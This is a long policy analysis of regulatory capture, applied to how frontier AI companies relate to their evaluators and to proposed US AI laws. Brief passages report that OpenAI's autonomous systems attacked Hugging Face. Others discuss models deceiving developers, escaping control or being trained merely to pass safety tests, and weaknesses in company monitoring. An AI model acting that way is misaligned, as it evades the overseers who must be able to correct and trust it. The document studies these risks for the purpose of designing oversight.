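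Two further results count against the innocent explanation that examiners admired certain firms' work, approved more of it, and later wanted to join them. The leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left also favored firms near their old university, an area where they were more likely to end up working, but examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. Neither result proves that anyone made a deal, and Tabakovic and Wollmann say that an unspoken understanding would produce the same patterns.

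Evidence from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suggests the opposite. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 accounting fraud cases between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent later joined private law firms, which the study ranked by how often they defended clients against the SEC. Lawyers who went to a firm at the 75th percentile had won 28 percent more in damages than those who went to a firm in the middle of the ranking. They were also about 7 percent more likely to have brought charges against the chief executive.

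The likely reason is that law firms want to hire people who know the rules and can win, which gives ambitious government lawyers good reason to win cases. DeHaan and colleagues found the extra toughness only among lawyers who joined specialist firms, and it remained after the researchers allowed for education, experience and the likelihood of leaving. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the best lawyers were more likely to get outside offers.

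On certain measures, however, they found weaker enforcement when these lawyers worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or joined firms with many former SEC staff. The study also covers only cases in which the SEC filed civil charges, so it leaves out any investigation a lawyer dropped as a favor to a future employer. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) still considered the research on the SEC inconclusive.

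The patent and SEC findings are compatible. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same examiner treated different firms, while deHaan and colleagues mostly compared lawyers with one another. An official could work hard on every case and still go easy on the one firm that might offer a job. The type of work also matters, because a tough prosecutor attracts attention by winning in court, while an examiner who rejects a firm's application may just annoy it.

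Studies of other fields are also mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that earlier research on bank examiners tended not to find capture. Credit rating analysts, who work for private companies, gave slightly better ratings to their future employers. At the Department of Agriculture, which approves genetically engineered crops, companies got faster approval only shortly before a regulator left to become their in-house lobbyist, according to *Caught in the Revolving Door*. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2025) found in *Navigating the Revolving Door* that senior federal regulators who had moved between government and business enforced rules more strictly than those who had not, but this could be because agencies with stricter rules hire more people from business.

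### What cooling-off periods do

The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, which temporarily restricts what officials may do after they leave. American federal law permanently bars former officials from representing a company in a specific dispute or contract they handled in government. Senior officials must wait one year before lobbying their old colleagues, and the most senior must wait two, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments*. These rules mostly restrict lobbying, so a former official can often take a job with the company immediately and advise it behind the scenes.

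Even so, federal employees seem to care about the restrictions, some of which apply only above a certain salary. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, examined payroll data on 22 million federal employees and found an unusual number of salaries just below that level, especially at agencies with broad regulatory powers. Some people were apparently giving up higher pay to avoid the restrictions. So the rules make outside jobs less valuable, but they may also keep capable people out of senior positions. ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) adds that stricter limits could discourage talented people from joining the government at all.

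Fisman, O'Donnell and Vannutelli (2025) found a cost of this kind among state legislators. Where states imposed cooling-off periods, fewer new candidates ran for office and more incumbents kept their seats. Regulators, unlike legislators, don't have to win elections, but the result still makes the worry about recruitment more believable. The best length for a cooling-off period probably also varies between agencies, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues.

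None of these studies shows that a cooling-off period makes regulators stricter while they are in office. Taking officials off any case involving a company they hope to join is a more direct approach. That would deal with the pattern at the Department of Agriculture, where officials favored companies just before moving to them. It would not have helped much at the patent office, where examiners favored many possible employers in the same area.

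### Investigators, advocates, courts and reporters

An accident investigator that can't make rules, such as the National Transportation Safety Board, has no rules of its own to defend. The board could therefore blame both Pacific Gas and Electric and its regulators for the San Bruno explosion, and California soon ended the exemption for old pipes. But others can ignore the board, which urged railroads to adopt automatic train control for decades before Congress required it in 2008. Investigators also usually arrive after the damage, which is one reason Whitehouse has proposed an inspector general who would look for capture across the government. The idea is plausible, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own inspector general uncovered the two votes on Davis-Besse, but that inquiry also came after the hole was found.

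Consumer advocates are supposed to represent the public at every hearing, as lawyers do for companies. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz studied such programs in state insurance regulation and, according to Moss and Carpenter, thinks they work best when the advocates share a clear purpose and have both expertise and public legitimacy. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't show how much customers gained. Companies can also buy off an opponent, as FirstEnergy did when it paid Sam Randazzo, the industrial customers' lawyer. Public funding would make advocates harder to buy off but expose them to the same budget cuts as the regulator.

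American agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. In 1987 Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that legislators impose such procedures to keep control of agencies. The legal scholar Steven Croley thinks public notice mainly helps reporters and public interest groups, because large companies would find out what an agency was planning anyway. Susan Webb Yackee's research on the Department of Transportation suggests that comments from state and local officials can act as a counterweight to business. But the process takes time, and a company that likes the existing rules can use it to delay new ones.

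Courts can overturn a decision that the agency can't justify, and federal judges have jobs for life, so they have little to fear from a company. But courts can act only if someone with the right to sue does so, and winning may not change much. The Federal Communications Commission lost the Hush-A-Phone case in 1956 and then let AT&T keep most of its ban for another 12 years. Companies go to court too, as the railroads did against the Interstate Commerce Commission in the 1890s.

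Press coverage has sometimes helped the public defeat a well-organized industry. Moss and Carpenter describe how Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste in 1980, over the chemical industry's fierce objections, after national news reports about the contaminated neighborhood of Love Canal. A study of the early twentieth century found that members of Congress were more likely to depart from their usual voting patterns after an exposé on the issue being voted on. But reporters prefer dramatic stories, so they are unlikely to cover a slow problem, such as corrosion under a reactor lid, until someone discovers the damage.

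The table rates the evidence that each remedy works, which is often weaker than the evidence that the problem exists. For comparison, it includes the remedy tested in Gujarat, independent payment of auditors.

| Remedy | Form of capture it addresses | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing power between agencies | Corrosive or entry-barrier capture through private deals | Mixed: good in theory, but splits can backfire |
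| Independent accident investigators | Corrosive | Moderate: individual cases, mostly after disasters |
| Protected funding | Corrosive | Weak: a few examples |
| In-house expertise and separate careers | Cultural capture and dependence on company information | Moderate: theory and a small comparison of agencies |
| Cooling-off periods | Corrosive or entry-barrier capture through job offers | Weak: they affect careers, but no clear effect on decisions |
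| Consumer advocates | Entry-barrier and corrosive | Weak: no good measure of results |
| Open procedure and court review | Entry-barrier and corrosive | Moderate: many cases, but companies benefit too |
| Press and public attention | Corrosive | Fairly strong for mine safety, but often only after a death |
| Auditors whom the company neither chooses nor pays | Corrosive | Strong for pollution: a randomized trial |

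## How close are frontier AI companies to the bodies that assess them?

In the Gujarat trial, auditors became more honest once the factories no longer chose or paid them. Some of the nonprofits that now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI take no payment from the companies, but the companies still choose which nonprofits to let in. Nearly all of this work concerns safety, and no American or European regulator sets prices for AI or decides who may enter the business.

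### Who can insist on testing a model?

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's technology department and grew out of a task force that the government funded with £100 million in 2023, so AI companies can't threaten its budget. But no law lets the institute demand access to a model or delay a release. It tests new models because companies agree to the tests, and a company that disliked the results could stop cooperating.

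The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models under voluntary agreements and can't block a release. It is part of the Commerce Department and was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the EU AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so the office has had little time to show how it will use them.

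METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has no legal powers, so its access depends on the companies' goodwill. For a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited written reasoning. METR is well funded. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, while Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024.

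Outside Europe, the main assessors all need a frontier AI company's invitation to assess it. Even the Massachusetts railroad board of 1869, which could not set rates, could demand information from the railroads.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise. By then the public had learned that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

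Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and office space, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic is also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish than METR.

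A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information and to delay publication. The table compares three of the arrangements. The METR row describes an assessment that began in August, before Anthropic announced its new terms.

| Evaluator | Staff and time | Access | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can still disclose |
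|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Equal to about 2.5 full-time people for 11 weeks | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | How redactions affected its conclusions |
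| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected safety tests | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused |

The fullest account of OpenAI's terms comes from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace, but pays it nothing else. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings. Transluce warns that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

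The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most worrying of these terms. The board committee will see those results, but the public and the government won't. A company's most capable model is often one it has not yet released, and a model can do harm inside the company if it deceives its developers or escapes their control.

Apollo Research tests whether models might work against their developers. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve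 OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with that employee.

This rule protects the company from rumors and misunderstandings, but employees often know things that never reach an official file. An outsider's best chance of hearing about the 2012 simulator test might have been a casual conversation with a Boeing employee who knew about it.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group, who pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

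Goodfire sells tools for examining what happens inside a model, and OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a company is a poor choice of independent inspector for a client that might want to buy it.

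### What METR has been able to report

METR has already published several criticisms of Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report about AI speeding up AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR thought was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

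In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The METR reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

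This review did not result from the new access, although it appeared five days after Anthropic's announcement. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal version of the report, and they worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic did not veto it and made no redactions. This is mildly encouraging about Anthropic, but a company that lets a tolerable review be published can still use its veto to block the next one.

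METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a better idea of what deep access can produce. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

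That finding matters because many people fear that AI could soon improve itself faster than anyone can supervise it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions and describe the redacted evidence in general terms, but nobody else can check how it reached those conclusions.

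A committee of the British House of Commons wrote to Anthropic on November 27 about METR's report. In a reply dated December 4, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The secrecy may be justified, since publishing research methods could speed up the race that worries the committee. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from the secrecy, and it alone decided what a committee of elected legislators could see.

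In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. It also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

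James Kwak's account of cultural capture fits this situation closely. METR's evaluators and the companies' safety researchers belong to the same small profession, and many share the same worries about AI. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and helped write the October review, used to work at OpenAI. Kwak would expect people in that position to give the companies the benefit of the doubt.

METR's reports don't read that way, since they repeatedly fault Anthropic's reasoning. But in both of its reviews of the August risk report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. METR may be right. It may also be reluctant to reach a conclusion that could end its access, and outsiders can't rule this out from the published evidence.

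*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A company can report good scores on its safety tests, but training may only have taught the model to pass them. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree widely, as examiners did over Goldman Sachs's conflict-of-interest policy. Even a lenient evaluator could defend every sentence of a report.

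Gyges's point about authority is the strongest. Bank examiners are government employees, and a bank has to answer their questions. Anthropic has voluntarily given up its veto over METR's conclusions, but it could still end the arrangement.

### Seventeen interviews

Evaluators are only one route by which companies might influence oversight. In January and February 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, conducted 17 interviews with experts on AI policy, including a congressional staffer, academics and people at think tanks. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers asked how the industry influences American policy and counted the interviews that mentioned each channel as important:

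| Channel of influence | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Information management, or withholding and selecting facts | 9 |
| Status, or officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

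Most of these channels are subtler than a bribe or a job offer. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details because they have far more data than anyone else, and compared debating them to arguing with the military about its own statistics. An expert at a research organization described industry figures who dismiss outside critics as out of date and say that people who build AI know there is nothing to fear.

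Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two doubted that it was happening. One said AI companies did not yet have enough business to defend. That reason no longer holds, because the leading companies now sell their models worldwide. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars, which is still a good argument.

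Most of the experts did not think AI policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it was. Their sample was small and not random. They showed each interviewee a list of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some answers. The counts reflect what informed people were worried about in early 2024, before the United States, Britain or the European Union was enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI. They don't measure how often a channel changed a policy.

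### Two hundred and forty-nine instances

Birhane, Angius and colleagues drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms" of regulatory capture, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what AI can do, and searched for them in 100 news articles. Their 2026 study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, led from Trinity College Dublin, found 249 instances. The most common mechanisms involved shaping public debate, or breaking and reinterpreting laws on privacy, copyright, competition and labor. The most common argument against regulation, that it stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

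The number depends heavily on which articles the researchers chose. They took 25 from a collection they had built while discussing capture, and 75 from a systematic search of Reuters stories published around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from their own collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters stories. For the revolving door, the figures were 24 percent and 5 percent. The Reuters figures are the better guide, though stories about summits are especially likely to show companies and governments together.

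Two people read each article separately. They picked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanisms in common in 35, then settled their differences by discussion. So readers who knew the definitions well often disagreed about whether an article described capture and, if so, which kind.

A larger problem is that many of the 249 instances would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. A company that violates copyright, for example, hasn't necessarily changed what any regulator does. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or whether these mechanisms affected any rules. Even so, they urge governments to treat the problem as an emergency, which a count of news stories can't justify. The study is more useful as a list of tactics to investigate.

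### Lobbying, elections and jobs

Lobbying is easier to measure. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States grew 120 percent in 2023, and that industry had hired 85 percent of them. Senior members of the European Commission held 77 percent of their registered meetings on AI that year with industry. One trade association spent $25 million on advertisements about the benefits of AI.

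AI companies and their investors also spend money on elections. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are among the backers of a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns. According to Birhane and colleagues, its backers pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safety rules.

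Moss and Decker found in their study of the broadcasters of 1927 that a divided industry is harder to accuse of capture. Politicians who offend one side can hope for help from the other. But companies with a stake in the result fund both sides, and both sides could oppose a rule that would be good for the public.

People also move between government and the companies. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed said that Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from parts of the EU's AI Act. A third recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had gone to work for Microsoft. Microsoft was the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Technology companies have also helped to pay for congressional staff with technical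 backgrounds. These staff can explain AI to their colleagues, but one interviewee, a former staffer, thought that more technical expertise in Congress sometimes made the strictest rules less likely.

The government institutes also hire from the industry. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An institute that refused to hire such people would struggle to understand the models it tests. Research on patent examiners and securities lawyers gives reasons to expect either leniency or toughness, and there seems to be no comparable study of AI evaluators yet.

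### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. The company has long called for regulation of AI, so many safety advocates were surprised by how weak it was. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes the main provisions:

- Outside evaluators would assess frontier companies for catastrophic risks. They would need no license, could certify themselves, and would have no official standards to meet.
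- To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The judge would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public.
- The bill would override state laws on frontier AI, including those in California, New York and Illinois, but not laws on subjects such as child safety. State courts and legislatures could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.
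- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the nonprofit LawAI, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". This is close to what happened under the old system in Gujarat, although the state at least licensed the auditors there.

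The court procedure is easier to defend, because a president who could block a model without convincing a judge might use that power to punish a company for its politics. Hashim attributes the bill partly to this fear, since the executive branch had already targeted Anthropic. The dismissal of a nuclear safety commissioner in 2025 suggests the concern is reasonable.

But the draft puts most of the burden of proof on the government. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the judge would have to consider the harm of blocking a model, but the bill does not mention the harm of failing to block it. The regulators who wanted to shut down Davis-Besse ended up with a similar burden, and evidence about a new AI model may be much less certain than evidence about steel.

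Hashim praises the draft's rules on company security, models that escape their developers' control, and AI that automates AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers the draft stronger than the main bill before Congress in some ways and weaker in others. But because it would override so much state law, he isn't sure it would be better than passing nothing.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. According to White's letter, Amodei published five principles for AI safety legislation in early December, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Although a principle in an essay is easier to offer than a clause in a bill, that limit would be much more demanding than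 anything Hashim describes in the draft.

### Are the rules too strict or too weak?

Critics accuse AI companies of two opposite kinds of capture. Some investors and developers say the big companies exaggerate AI's dangers so that governments will pass rules only big companies can afford to follow. This became a common charge in 2023, when Altman told a Senate committee that the government should consider licensing the most powerful models. The charge deserves to be taken seriously, because Peltzman's point about drug testing applies to AI safety assessments too. The former congressional staffer in Wei and colleagues' study suggested that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up.

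So far there is little evidence that this has happened. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a license to train or release a model, and the price of computing power keeps out more competitors than any safety rule does. Anthropic's draft would be poorly suited to excluding rivals, since evaluators would not need a license or have to meet any standards, and so should be cheap to hire. Wei and colleagues also note that some of the loudest complaints about capture come from people with a financial interest in avoiding regulation.

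Safety advocates make the opposite accusation, that the companies are keeping the rules weak, and there is more evidence for this. Wei and colleagues report that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public. In Europe, companies tried to narrow the definition of an advanced model so that fewer models would fall under the strictest rules. Birhane and colleagues report that European officials diluted a code of practice for general-purpose AI at each stage of drafting, with industry taking part, until its protections for human rights became optional.

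Both accusations could be true of the same law. It could require expensive paperwork that burdens small companies and still do little to stop a dangerous model.

### Applying the three-part test

Carpenter and Moss's test starts with a model of the public interest, which is hard to define. In interviews with Wei and colleagues, experts named 14 goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to encouraging innovation. For the most serious risks, a reasonable standard is that a company should not release or widely use a powerful model until someone independent has good evidence that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

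The next step in the test is to check whether policy has moved away from that standard and toward the industry. The United States has no federal law on frontier AI safety for a regulator to abandon. A weak draft bill is not yet policy, and Anthropic said it would revise part of the wording after people objected. The European code of practice is a better candidate for such a shift, because officials weakened an earlier version. But the change that Birhane and colleagues describe concerned human rights, so it is not direct evidence about catastrophic risks.

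There is plenty of evidence that AI companies have tried to influence policy, but nobody has yet shown how much their efforts changed it. Governments have their own reasons to regulate AI lightly, including economic growth and competition with China, just as the American government had its own reasons to promote nuclear power in the 1950s. To separate the companies' influence from the governments' own motives, researchers would need the drafts of a rule, the companies' requests and the officials' reasons for each change.

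The test fits the embedded evaluators poorly because they are not regulators. With them, the danger is closer to the kind of supervisor Richard Olney recommended to the railroads in 1892, one that satisfies the public without having much power. It would be a warning sign if Anthropic or OpenAI began to cite METR's visits as a reason not to have government inspectors. Amodei has so far asked for legislation as well as voluntary evaluation, which is some evidence that Anthropic isn't using evaluation to avoid regulation. But Congress has not yet passed a law giving inspectors the right to stay when a company asks them to leave.

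## How could AI oversight be designed to resist capture?

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI. Each would let the federal government block a dangerous model, a legal power CAISI lacks. The proposals differ on who should test a model and whether it needs approval before release. Details like these largely determine where a company could try to influence the result.

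### Three proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It grew out of a seven-week-old, 269-page discussion draft, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. On December 2, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy released the text of the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft.

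The table follows *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which compares the three proposals as they stood on December 4.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | One party | One party | Both parties |
| Safety standards | No binding federal ones | A federal regulator decides whether to approve a model | The government sets them |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the company |
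| License needed for release | No | Yes | No, but a model must meet the standards |
| Can the government block a model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | The government could impose them |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company uses a model internally, not just before it sells one. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

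The row on state laws reflects a recent change. As of July, the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Now a company would have to satisfy both the federal government and the strictest state, so it couldn't choose the more lenient regulator, as some banks have done. The drawback is that states may make conflicting demands, as they did over railroad couplers in the 1880s.

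### Who writes the standard?

All three proposals would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and the two duties proved incompatible. CAISI, the federal AI testing center, may already have this problem. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently a new name that pairs promoting innovation with setting standards. A separate safety agency would avoid the conflict, but it would take longer to set up and would compete with the existing center for a small pool of specialists.

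Without binding federal standards, verifiers under the FRONTIER Act might end up judging a company by its own safety plan, which would let the company decide what counts as safe. Japanese officials did something similar when they asked power companies to justify the guideline on blackouts. An AI regulator will need the companies' data, but its own staff should write the reasons for each standard, and it should publish any wording that a company suggests.

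Government standards also go out of date. The FCC had to grant waivers when its telephone limits fell behind new products, and AI models change much faster than telephones did. Congress could put the goal in the law and let the agency revise the tests every few months. But frequent revisions would give companies more chances to weaken the tests, and few outsiders would have time to follow every change.

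### Who tests, and who pays the tester?

A government evaluator who was present would have known about the simulator test that Boeing employees failed to report to the FAA. This supports the SAFE AI Act's approach, but a drawback is that the government must find, pay and keep people whom AI companies also want to hire.

That may be more manageable than it sounds, because there are few companies to inspect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

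Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, prefers private verifiers. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he supported the July version of the FRONTIER Act and argued that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law. He wanted "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Competition should encourage better testing methods, but verifiers will compete to please whoever hires them. If developers do the hiring, the cheapest and least demanding firm has an advantage.

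An AI law could follow the Gujarat trial by collecting a fee from every frontier developer and having the regulator assign verifiers from an approved list. The list would be short, though. If only four firms were qualified and the regulator picked at random, a company would still have a one in four chance of getting the one it preferred. Random assignment also ignores how well a verifier's skills fit the model, which might matter more than it does in pollution audits.

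Current American policy seems to be heading the other way. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, this will resemble the old system in Gujarat.

The July FRONTIER Act included a milder safeguard, a yearly report by Congress's audit agency on whether the verifiers were independent of the AI industry (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). The report could reveal that verifiers were becoming too close to their clients, but Congress would still have to act on the findings.

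### What can evaluators see and publish?

Railroads apparently failed to report many injuries until Congress made them report accidents under oath. A government that relies on voluntary disclosure can't know whether AI companies are hiding anything comparable. Evaluators need a legal right to see training records and internal test results and to talk to employees in private, and withholding information should carry a penalty.

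Giving outsiders access to a company's most capable model creates a security risk, because each one is another person a thief or a foreign intelligence service might target. Employees may also write less down if they expect an inspector to read it, which would leave everyone with a poorer record.

Carmen Segarra's experience at the New York Fed shows why evaluators should be able to record their findings before managers edit them. An AI law could let each evaluator file a signed finding, including any disagreement with colleagues, before the company or the evaluator's own managers can ask for changes. The agency might receive some hasty or mistaken findings, and companies would worry about leaks.

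Publication is harder, because a full report might help a criminal misuse the model or a rival copy it. But the company should not decide alone what the public can read. It would be better to send the complete report to the regulator and to legislators with security clearance, and to let an official outside the company decide what to remove from the public version. Officials could also abuse secrecy to protect a favored company or hide their own mistakes.

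### What if the tests aren't finished in time?

If a law lets developers release a model once a testing deadline passes, and the evaluator can't block the release, the evaluator has little influence over any model it doesn't finish testing. The Institute for Security and Technology made a similar criticism of an earlier blueprint for federal rules, concluding that the blueprint's requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

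Suppose an agency can thoroughly test 8 models a year and companies submit 20. If companies may release models once a deadline passes, 12 of them reach the public each year without a finished test. If companies must wait for the test, the backlog grows by 12 a year, unless the agency does only 40 percent of the work each model needs. Neither rule makes up for a shortage of staff, but the first gives companies a reason to keep the agency small. They could weaken oversight of every model by lobbying against the agency's budget, and few voters would notice.

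If unfinished tests hold up a release, companies have a reason to want a well-staffed agency. In 1992 American drug companies agreed to pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, in return for target dates for its decisions. But in 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved shortly before these dates were more likely to have serious safety problems later, although the FDA disputed their data.

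The Davis-Besse case, in which the burden of proof shifted from the company to the NRC's staff, is a good argument for making AI companies wait until testing is finished. An AI law could prevent that shift by stating that an unfinished test does not count as a pass. It could also pause the review deadline whenever a company hands over information late.

The cost is that useful models arrive later. Whether that is worth it depends on how dangerous the model might be. Let p be the chance that it would cause a disaster if released now, q the chance that the remaining tests would reveal the problem and prevent the disaster, and H the harm. Let D be the cost of each month of delay and t the number of months. Waiting makes sense if

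p × q × H > D × t

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the delay would last two months and cost $200 million a month, the tests would catch half of such problems, and a disaster would do $100 billion of harm. Waiting would then be worthwhile if the chance of a disaster were above 0.8 percent. For a product that could do at most $1 billion of harm, the chance would have to be above 80 percent.

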